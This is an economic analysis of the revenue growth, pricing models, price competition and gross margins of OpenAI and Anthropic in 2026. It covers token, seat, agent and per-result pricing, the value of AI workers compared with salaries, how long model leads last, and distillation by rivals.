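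The combined series also includes revenue that has little to do with AI labor. ChatGPT subscriptions brought in about three quarters of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, and someone who pays for ChatGPT to plan a holiday isn't replacing an employee. OpenAI has since added an advertising business with a run rate of $3 billion. OpenAI can spend this revenue on chips too, but it is weak evidence of demand for AI workers.

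Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture capital investor in OpenAI, thinks revenue is the wrong measure and prefers to count tokens. He says OpenAI's share of tokens is growing because it charges less. Token share might be a good guide to which models people will use in 2030, but a developer has to pay for compute in dollars, so a growing share finances a lead only if it eventually brings in more revenue.

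### Earlier companies that grew this fast

In a post on OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI looked for American companies that had grown from less than $1 billion in yearly revenue to more than $10 billion within three years. It found four in the past fifty years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Moderna, during the pandemic, clearly grew faster than OpenAI. Google was the only one of the four that later reached $100 billion in yearly revenue.

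Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion has taken companies much longer. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, while Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight. The median growth rate among the seven companies that did it within a decade was about 30 percent a year. Nvidia grew modestly for most of its eight years, then slightly more than doubled its revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI considers this the most encouraging precedent for OpenAI.

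The post also describes two companies that more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere did it in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both companies leveled off and declined over the next two years. The search relied largely on asking chatbots, with some manual checking, so it may have missed cases.

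Anthropic has since grown faster than most of these precedents. The growth rate in its filing implies revenue of just under $0.4 billion in 2024, and it made $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, eleven times the total for 2025. OpenAI is growing faster than it planned. At the time of Epoch AI's post, it projected that revenue would grow 2.3 times in 2026, from $13 billion to about $30 billion. Its revenue in the first nine months was $22.4 billion, and if it stays at its September rate through the fourth quarter, the year will total about $35 billion.

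No one knows how much further revenue can grow. Epoch AI roughly estimated that OpenAI could earn about $220 billion a year, assuming that current and near-term products could make all remote-compatible work 10 percent more productive and that OpenAI could capture a tenth of the value. The two companies' run rates added up to about $131 billion at the end of October, or 60 percent of that estimate. In a cruder calculation, You and Bye find that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They use this to show that growth must slow within those six years unless AI transforms the whole economy, not to forecast revenue.

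### The slowdown during 2026

Sacra calculates that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, a rate that would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. The third-quarter figure understates the slowdown because it includes the effect of growth that had already taken place by July. The run rate rose by about $18 billion between May and the end of July, but by only $6 billion in August and September together, a pace that would give growth of about 70 percent over a year. In October it rose by $10 billion.

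Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so a larger base doesn't explain the slowdown. The two companies together added $7.8 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third, so customers' spending on AI was still accelerating in dollar terms while Anthropic's share of the increase fell.

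Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak quarter mainly to the models. He says users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Competition is the more convincing explanation, because a seasonal dip should have hurt OpenAI too, and its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the same quarter. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

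Then the companies swapped places again. OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The Journal's sources largely blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic had already rebounded in October, consistent with Mowshowitz's guess that its growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. Both companies' revenue now seems to respond within weeks to how good their latest model is, which matters for whether either could become entrenched.

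The two companies' combined revenue growth had also slowed by then. You and Bye had seen early signs of this in August. Combined revenue had nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again. It rose from $94 billion around the start of August to $131 billion at the end of October, a rate of nearly fourfold a year. If Epoch AI's $105 billion is used as the starting point, the rate is about 2.4-fold a year. The $94 billion figure is the better starting point because it counts OpenAI's revenue the same way as the October figure. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but both rates are far below 7.5-fold a year.

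OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed in a similar way before. After ChatGPT's launch, the company's annualized revenue grew more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, then threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the surge from coding agents might fade in the same way, unless better models become useful for another large category of work.

As its growth slowed, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of the compute it rented at short notice. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Relative to OpenAI's revenue, however, the loss was smaller than in the second quarter. Headlines about a $104 billion loss at Anthropic refer to its net loss for nine months, most of which came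 from revaluing convertible notes and derivatives as the company became more valuable.

Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its terms more strictly. It attributes 5 to 7 percent of its revenue to customers who break them, which would be between $850 million and $1.2 billion in the third quarter. A related concern is distillation, in which another developer pays to use a model and trains its own model on the answers. Such sales help fund a developer's lead, but they also help its rivals catch up. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the amended filing gave no further detail on how much revenue comes from it.

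### The $100 billion pace

Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on September 30, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. This figure, from the later filing, is below the $100 billion a year that the press linked with the company that month. In August, You and Bye did write that revenue had reached $100 billion a year, but they meant Anthropic and OpenAI together.

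Reuters' sources claimed, more cautiously, that Anthropic would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. From $81 billion, that would require growth of about 11 percent a month in November and December. The company grew by 14 percent in October, and at that rate it would reach about $105 billion. At the pace of August and September, it would reach only about $88 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, points to a warning in the fine print of the filing that growth may slow sharply.

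## What buyers pay for frontier models and AI workers

How far revenue from AI labor can grow depends partly on how much an AI worker is worth to the firm that uses it. A firm won't pay more for one than it saves, which puts a ceiling on the price:

ceiling = (cost of the employee × share of the work the AI does) − cost of supervision − cost of errors

Take an engineer who costs her employer $150,000 a year. If AI does half her tasks, it frees $75,000 worth of her time. Checking the AI's work takes a tenth of her time, or $15,000. If she catches every mistake, the employer would pay at most $60,000 a year for the AI, or $5,000 a month.

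Mistakes can quickly wipe that out. Suppose the AI does 1,000 tasks a year and each mistake the engineer misses costs $3,000 to fix. Twenty missed mistakes, or one in fifty tasks, would cost $60,000 and bring the ceiling to zero. Several smaller problems can add up to the same result. If the engineer has to redo a fifth of the AI's tasks, the AI frees only $60,000 worth of her time. If she also spends a fifth of her time on checking, that costs $30,000, and ten missed mistakes cost another $30,000, which leaves the AI worth nothing to her employer even though it gets nearly four in five tasks right.

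By the same arithmetic, a fairly modest gain in reliability can raise an AI worker's value from nothing to $60,000 a year, which may help explain the sudden jump in sales of coding agents.

Supervising agents still takes a lot of time, even at the companies that build the models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

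The formula assumes that the employer can use the time AI frees. If an engineer has nothing useful to do with that time, the company saves no money. But the formula can understate what a firm would pay, because firms also use AI for work they would never have hired anyone to do and for work they need by the next morning.

### Paying by the token, the seat, the agent or the result

How a developer charges determines who loses money when a job fails or takes longer than expected. Most of the prices in the table come from the late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* and the early October version of Anthropic's *Pricing*. The subscription price is older and comes from *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a report by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

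| What the buyer pays for | Example | Who pays if the job runs long | Who pays if the job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written | Buyer | Buyer |
| A seat (a subscription for one person) | ChatGPT Pro: $200 a month in early 2025 | Seller, up to a usage limit | Buyer |
| An agent's time | Claude Managed Agents: $0.08 an hour plus tokens; OpenAI's voice agents: $3 an hour while active | Buyer | Buyer |
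| A result | Anthropic's web search: one cent a search, free if the search returns an error | Seller | Seller |

Subscriptions work well for chat because people can't type questions fast enough to cost the seller much. Agents can use far more tokens. Quartz (2026) cites a Stanford study in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer named Steinberger who ran 100 coding agents for a month at about $13,000 each. No ordinary subscription could cover that, so sellers cap subscribers' usage. OpenAI, for example, sets five-hour and weekly limits.

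Anthropic's hourly fee for agents is small compared with its charge for tokens. In the company's example, a one-hour coding session in which an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 70.5 cents, of which the hourly fee is 8 cents. If agents were sold at a flat monthly price, the seller would bear the risk that a job runs long. The coding agent Devin was sold this way in January 2025, at $500 a month. Strange Loop Canon calculated that this came to $3 to $4 an hour over a normal working month, but described Devin as not yet good enough.

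Charging by result would change who benefits when models become more reliable. If each attempt at a task uses $20 of tokens and half the attempts succeed, a success costs $40 on average. A better model that uses the same $20 per attempt but succeeds 80 percent of the time lowers that cost to $25. The buyer keeps the $15 saving when paying by the token, but the seller keeps it when charging a fixed price per success. The developer with the most reliable model would therefore gain from charging by result, at least until a rival offered a lower price.

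Charging for finished work is difficult because buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as success, and buyers have an incentive to hand over their hardest jobs. Neither company's price list for developers includes a price for finished work, such as a repaired program or a reviewed contract. Anthropic does negotiate custom terms with large customers, so such deals may exist privately.

### The $20,000 agent

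In 2025 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI planned to sell agents for monthly fees close to a salary. According to The Decoder's summary, an agent for well-paid office work would cost $2,000 a month, one for software development $10,000, and one for PhD-level research $20,000. OpenAI told some investors that agents could eventually bring in 20 to 25 percent of its revenue, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*.

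An agent priced at $10,000 a month costs $120,000 a year. To be worth that to the employer in the example, it would have to do 80 percent of the engineer's work without supervision or costly mistakes. The $2,000-a-month agent costs $24,000 a year, well below the $60,000 ceiling.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have put these agents on public sale. By November 2026 its price list included specialist models for law, life sciences and cybersecurity, but they were priced by the token. The list covers only sales to software developers, so OpenAI may still have monthly contracts with large companies.

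Some users now use tokens worth as much as those monthly prices. Steinberger's $13,000 per agent is above the planned price of a software developer agent, although The Next Web adds that an optimized setup would have cost about $3,000. Among OpenAI researchers ranked by agent use, the median used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, or about $12,600 over a month of 21 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

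These researchers don't pay for their tokens, and OpenAI values the tokens at list price, which is presumably more than they cost to produce. But OpenAI could have sold at least some of that capacity to customers, so it would hardly give a typical researcher $150,000 a year in tokens at list price if it thought the resulting work was worth only a few thousand dollars.

In 2025, FutureSearch's median forecast was that agents would earn OpenAI $3.7 billion a year by mid-2027, mostly from $200-a-month research assistants, and that there would be no AI software engineers. Coding agents arrived well before then, and customers could buy them without paying anything close to a salary.

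### The premium for the best model

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell several models at very different prices. The table gives the standard price per million tokens in November 2026, first for tokens the model reads and then for tokens it writes. The price of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. The price of Claude Haiku 5.5 comes from MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026*.

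| Tier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Top | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| Upper middle | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10 | Claude Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 |
| Lower middle | GPT-6.1 Terra: $1 / $5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: $2 / $10 |
| Cheap | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 (more for long prompts) |

At both companies, the top model costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest and two to eight times as much as the mid-priced models.

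The premium for top models over cheap ones has grown, even though the top models have become cheaper. In April 2026 Anthropic's best model was Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026). That was 25 times the price of Haiku 4.5, which was still Anthropic's listed cheap model in early October. The top price has since fallen by about two thirds, but the cheap price then fell by nine tenths with the release of Haiku 5.5. The premium over mid-priced models has shrunk. Mythos Preview cost about eight times as much as Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Sonnet 5.5.

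A modest difference in quality can justify a large premium. Suppose the top model can do half of the engineer's tasks and a middle model can do 40 percent, with the same amount of checking. The ceilings are then $60,000 and $45,000. If the middle model costs $3,000 a year, the employer would pay up to $18,000 for the top one, because it saves another $15,000. The employer would then be paying six times the price for a quarter more work. On tasks that both models do equally well, the employer would pay nothing extra for the top model.

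Prices per token can also be a poor guide to prices per job. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol, so it is cheaper for any job it can finish with less than a quarter of the tokens Sol needs. OpenAI advertised the first Astra model partly by saying that it needed fewer tokens and retries. CloudZero reports that Anthropic's latest top model, Fable 5.2, costs 20 percent less per token than Fable 5.1, but that independent testers found it cost roughly twice as much per task at its highest effort setting. It must therefore have used about two and a half times as many tokens.

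There is little public evidence on how many buyers choose the top tier. In January 2025, according to FutureSearch, at least 125,000 of ChatGPT's 15.5 million paying consumers had the $200 Pro subscription. Pro subscribers were less than 1 percent of paying consumers but accounted for nearly 6 percent of consumer sales. Business customers may well behave differently, since they can compare the price of a subscription with an employee's salary.

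Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80 percent and its middle model by 20 percent, but didn't change the price of its best model. Perhaps buyers of the best model cared less about price or had fewer alternatives. However, Axios found that customers in general were becoming much more interested in price.

A developer's top model could bring in most of its revenue even with a small share of usage. If 5% of tokens came from Astra and the rest from Luna, Astra would bring in about 80% of OpenAI's revenue from the two models.

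### The cost of long tasks

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used one of METR's charts to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace.

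A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour, whether the task was long or short. The AI agents were cheapest on tasks well within their abilities, where they cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and failed half the time. If a buyer has to pay for the failures too, o3 cost about $700 for each hour of successful work.

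Ord concludes that the hourly cost of the best agents is probably rising, so that agents will be able to do many tasks before it makes economic sense to use them. He treats this as moderate evidence, since he looked at only a handful of models and didn't calculate a trend. He also suspects that the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated those models' prices from an older model's price.

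Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that agents use more compute partly because people give them larger tasks. A person would also charge more for a larger task, so a bigger bill doesn't by itself mean that AI is less competitive. Ord's hourly figures account for task size, because he divides the cost of each task by the time a person would need.

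A more serious problem for his conclusion is that costs fall quickly after a model's release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, notes that every model in his comparison was among the best available when it came out. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

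One of Epoch AI's examples comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million tokens to answer about 27 percent of them correctly. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes such savings to smaller models that learn from larger ones, shorter chains of reasoning, and better chips and software. It warns that small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the true cost may be falling more slowly.

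Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord looks at the newest capabilities and Epoch AI looks at a fixed level of capability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in a large collection of benchmark prices. The price of a given score fell remarkably fast, but much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models.

A leader may struggle to charge well above its costs. When its model first becomes able to do a valuable job, running the model may cost as much as hiring a person. If Epoch AI's rates applied, the $350 hour would cost $35 to $70 a year later, much less than an engineer, but by then rivals may be able to do the job too.

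Ord's figures are the prices users pay for tokens, which are higher than a developer's own costs. A developer with a gross margin like Anthropic's 85 percent could cut a price that was too close to the human wage and still make money. It is harder to say how much it could cut prices on the longest tasks, because an average margin includes a lot of easy work.

### Why the price can fall far below the wage

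A skilled engineer can charge $150,000 a year because skilled engineers are scarce and take years to train, while a developer can run another copy of an AI engineer as soon as it has a spare chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. In a separate report, summarized in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the organization calculates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. If supply keeps growing this quickly, the price of AI labor could end up closer to the cost of running it than to the wage of the person it replaces, even if the work is just as good.

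To sell that many agents, developers would also have to reach buyers with less valuable work. Suppose one million firms would each pay $60,000 a year for an AI engineer and another 19 million would pay $5,000. A developer charging $60,000 would take in $60 billion a year, while one charging $5,000 would sell to all 20 million firms and take in $100 billion. As long as agents are cheap to run, even a developer without rivals would choose the lower price, and the first million firms would pay $5,000 for an engineer they would have bought at $60,000. Competition could push the price lower still, because a firm choosing between two AI engineers can compare their prices with each other rather than with a person's salary.

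A developer would earn more if it could charge each customer according to the value of the work. OpenAI's price list suggests this is difficult. OpenAI charges the same for the legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra as for the ordinary one, even though lawyers bill much more for their time than most chatbot users do. Its life-sciences model also costs the same as the general model of its generation. Only the cybersecurity model costs more, at twice the general price, and OpenAI restricts who can use it.

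OpenAI has had more success charging for speed. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24 if the customer can wait up to eight hours, $40 at normal speed and $120 at the fastest speed. The fastest service will cost $240 from March 2027. A bank whose payment system has failed will probably pay for speed, while a student with an essay due next week won't, so OpenAI can charge the bank more without knowing anything about its business.

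Buyers also need to keep some of the savings. At a price of $60,000, the employer in the example gains nothing from using AI and still has to change how its engineers work. If it insists on keeping half the benefit, it will pay at most $30,000. The $60,000 ceiling may also fall, because an engineer who has to compete with AI might accept a lower salary, and the AI would then save the employer less.

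A shortage of chips would push prices back up. Epoch AI thinks compute may soon run short, especially for agents that handle long documents and long jobs. It expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. If there were only enough chips for one million AI engineers, a developer could charge the first million firms the full $60,000, and the other 19 million would have to use a cheaper model.

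## Price competition between near-equal models

A developer can charge close to what its AI labor is worth only if customers can't buy similar work more cheaply elsewhere. How far rivals push the price down depends mainly on how similar their models are to the developer's and whether they have spare chips.

### Identical models, better models and scarce chips

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the simplest theory of price competition in 1883. Suppose two developers sell identical AI engineers that each cost $1,000 a month to run, and a million firms would each pay up to $5,000 a month for one. If both developers charge $5,000, they split the market and each makes a profit of $2 billion a month. But if one drops its price to $4,900, it wins every customer and makes $3.9 billion. The other has to respond, and the undercutting continues until both charge $1,000. After that,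 a developer that raised its price would lose all its customers, and one that cut its price would lose money on every sale.

The $1,000 covers the cost of running the models but not of developing them. Two developers in this position could sell an enormous amount of AI labor and still have nothing left to spend on research or more chips. They might avoid such a price war if each expected the other to match every cut.

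Now suppose the leader's AI engineer is worth $6,500 a month to a firm, while the follower's is still worth $5,000. The follower can go as low as $1,000, which would leave the customer $4,000 better off. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $2,500. In general,

leader's price = follower's running cost + value of the quality gap to the buyer

Without a rival, the leader could charge $6,500. The formula uses the follower's cost, so if the follower learns to run its model for $500, the leader has to cut its price to $2,000 even if its own costs haven't changed.

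Firms with routine work gain little from a better model, so the leader may prefer to charge a high price and leave that work to the follower, which then also earns some profit.

The economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that Bertrand's argument, that sellers of identical products undercut each other until the price falls to cost, fails when neither seller can serve the whole market. A developer whose chips are all busy gains nothing by cutting its price. Suppose two developers sell identical AI engineers that each cost $1,000 a month to run. Firms want 4 million of them at that price, and 1,000 fewer for every dollar added. If each developer has enough chips for 1 million, the price settles at $3,000, three times the running cost, because firms then want exactly the 2 million available.

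David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that when sellers choose their capacity first and then compete on price, each limits its capacity because adding more would lower the price of everything it sells. In the example, if compute costs $1,000 per AI engineer and the two developers pay for it in advance, each buys enough for about 1.33 million engineers, and the price settles at about $2,333. With four developers the price would be $1,800, and with nine it would be $1,400.

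A leader with a better model can charge whatever the follower charges plus its quality premium. The table combines the cases, using the same illustrative numbers.

| Chips | Models | Leader's monthly price | Follower's monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Identical | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Plentiful | Leader's is better | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Scarce | Identical | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Scarce | Leader's is better | $4,500 | $3,000 |

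Scarcity raises the follower's price as well as the leader's, so a high margin doesn't show that a developer is pulling ahead. Suppose both developers use half their compute to serve customers and reinvest 80 percent of revenue, as in the earlier growth example. If the leader has the better model and chips are scarce, its compute grows by a factor of 1.8 a year and the follower's by 1.2. If chips are plentiful, the leader's compute only stays level, while the follower can afford just 40 percent of what it had. Plentiful chips would therefore be worse for a follower that lives on its own revenue, but they would leave the leader exposed to any rival with outside money. (These figures again hold the cost of compute fixed.)

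### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led it for 352 days, but no model since then has led for even 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

Developers' leads last longer than individual models' leads, because a company can overtake its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. The count also treats any increase in the score, even one small enough to be noise, as a change of leader.

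Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may put more pressure on prices than the leader's closest rival does. Several companies can host the same model, which comes close to Bertrand's case. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese developers, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

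Economists call the leader's premium a rent, meaning income from having something that others lack, and it ends when a rival catches up. If the leader in the example has a million customers and plentiful chips, its $1,500 premium brings in $1.5 billion a month. A four-month lead is worth $6 billion, a seven-week lead about $2.4 billion, and a lead as long as GPT-4's about $17 billion. If the model cost $5 billion to develop, the leader would earn that back in four months but not in seven weeks. If the follower closed the gap steadily instead of all at once, the four-month lead would bring in only $3 billion.

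Anthropic's accounts suggest that its rents are short-lived. *Anthropic's S-1*, by OnlyCFO, points out that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue. If developers have to replace their models this often, some research spending is really a cost of keeping current sales. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of it this way would lower Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55 percent, but acknowledges that the half is arbitrary. Customers may also move to a new model when the old one still suits them, so developers may not need to replace models this often.

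A takeoff could raise or lower the leader's rent, depending on whether followers speed up too. If AI progress doubled in speed and followers stayed four months behind, the leader's quality advantage would be about twice as large, and its premium might grow too. But if followers also doubled their speed and closed the original gap in two months, the leader would earn the same premium for half as long.

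In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the top model's lead over other models has really shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. He may be right about the market, but a percentage lead on the ECI is a poor guide to prices, because the index has no natural zero and a small improvement in reliability can make an AI worker far more valuable.

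### What has happened to prices

In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered about a third of the questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for 50 cents. Epoch AI studied six benchmarks and found that the token price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, which end in early 2025, so it is unsure whether they will persist.

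Newer models often use more tokens, so Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which fell more slowly, by about five- to tenfold a year. They also cite estimates that the cost of solving mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. According to the investment research company Morningstar, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is a decline of nearly sevenfold a year, within the five- to tenfold range.

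The record is quite different for whole price tiers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years (a decline of about 47 percent a year) and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years (about 36 percent a year). Flagship prices showed almost no trend, because new reasoning models cost far more than the existing flagships. This roughly fits the theory, since old capabilities have many sellers and new ones have few. But Du's data stop in early 2026, and the price of Anthropic's top model has since fallen by about two thirds.

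Falling prices reduce a developer's margin only if they fall faster than its costs. An online analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, found that prices fell more slowly for open-license models than for all models combined. The analysis suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of later proprietary ones. Hosts of open models presumably already had thinner margins, so the difference could be a rough sign of competition reducing proprietary margins. At Anthropic, however, costs fell faster than prices, and the gross margin rose from 12 to 85 percent in a year.

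Price cuts continued in September 2026, when Anthropic lowered the price of Opus by 20 percent. According to Tom's Hardware, the company claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the savings to lower prices and better efficiency, and says it made the cuts "while preserving our margins".

OpenAI's price cuts in July were deepest for its cheapest model, which is the easiest to replace. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Opus 5.5. If the two models use similar numbers of tokens for the same task, customers who stay with Opus must think its advantages are worth paying double.

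### Whether customers switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used three months of daily usage data from the OpenRouter marketplace to compare demand before and after three model releases in early 2025. Customers adopted each new model within weeks, but they didn't always abandon a competitor's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while two new Gemini models from Google gained usage without visibly reducing usage of other models.

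Claude 3.7 Sonnet also remained the most popular model in two large coding apps, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, a better fit with coding tools, or strengths that benchmarks missed. He interprets the results as evidence that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so a developer can keep some pricing power without having the best model. However, his data end only a few weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release and cover a small, unusual part of the market.

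The same apps used several companies' models at once, which Fradkin calls multi-homing. This makes switching easier, because an app that already works with two suppliers can send its next request to either. But an app that uses four models may have four groups of users, each loyal to a different model.

On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. It must therefore have earned roughly twice as much per unit of text as the other suppliers on average, and probably more. Customers seem to have moved their easy work to cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest. This helps Anthropic's margin as long as open models don't also become good enough for the hard work.

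Some executives who buy AI talk about switching to cheaper models. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the food-waste company Mill, called the risk of businesses doing so "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). He thinks some open models are just as good.

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than it had earned in the quarter just ended. It now gives up some of its margin to keep customers, offering discounts to those who commit to minimum spending over several years.

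Switching suppliers can be difficult even for customers who are free to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a note for investors, argues that businesses have built Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, into their compliance procedures and their systems for testing and releasing software, and that these ties are likely to outlast any lead on benchmarks. A bank that has spent months approving one supplier's security might well ignore a rival that is 20 percent cheaper.

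Frequent changes of leader can discourage switching. Suppose it costs a firm $3,000 to move one AI engineer's work to a new supplier that charges $500 a month less. The move takes six months to pay for itself, so if the old supplier will probably match the price within four months, the firm should stay. This doesn't apply to a firm that already uses both suppliers, because it has already paid to connect to each. The swings in OpenAI's share of OpenRouter spending during 2026 suggest that such customers do switch.

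### Copying the leader's model

A rival can shorten the leader's advantage through distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. Those answers are cheap compared with original research. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $4 million, while Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

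The leader could lose much more than it earns from those sales. If distillation cut the four-month lead in the earlier example to two months, the leader would lose $3 billion of rent in exchange for $4 million of revenue. Every follower that sold the copied ability would also push the price down further.

Distillation can't remove the lead entirely. A follower needs a fairly capable model to start with and chips to train and run it, and it can't begin until it has access to the leader's model. Distillation can also produce a model that does well on familiar questions but badly on unusual ones. It is hard to tell how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation, because a company that breaks a supplier's terms has little reason to publish the details.

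To keep rivals from learning from its model, the leader can block suspicious customers or hide the model's reasoning. The surest protection is to keep the best model in-house, but then the leader can't sell the model's work, so during a takeoff it could have to choose between earning money from the model and protecting it.

### Why margins have survived

A gross margin of 85 percent is far above what Bertrand competition predicts for sellers of identical products. Better models and loyal customers could explain part of it, but so could a shortage of chips. A developer that already has more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic says it does, has little reason to start a price war, even against a rival with an identical model.

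It is hard to tell from the accounts how much of the margin comes from quality and how much from scarcity. A margin from quality should last as long as the company stays ahead, but one from scarcity could shrink when the capacity that developers have ordered arrives. The company warns in its prospectus that differences between models may narrow and that it may have to cut token prices. Either could happen while it still owes money for its chips.

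Developers' commitments to pay for chips whether or not they use them could make price competition harsher. A developer with such commitments gains from any sale priced above its remaining costs. If $900 of the $1,000 monthly cost of an AI engineer is a fixed commitment, the developer would rather sell the work for $200 than leave the chips idle. If developers have enough spare capacity, competition could push the price well below the full cost of running the model.

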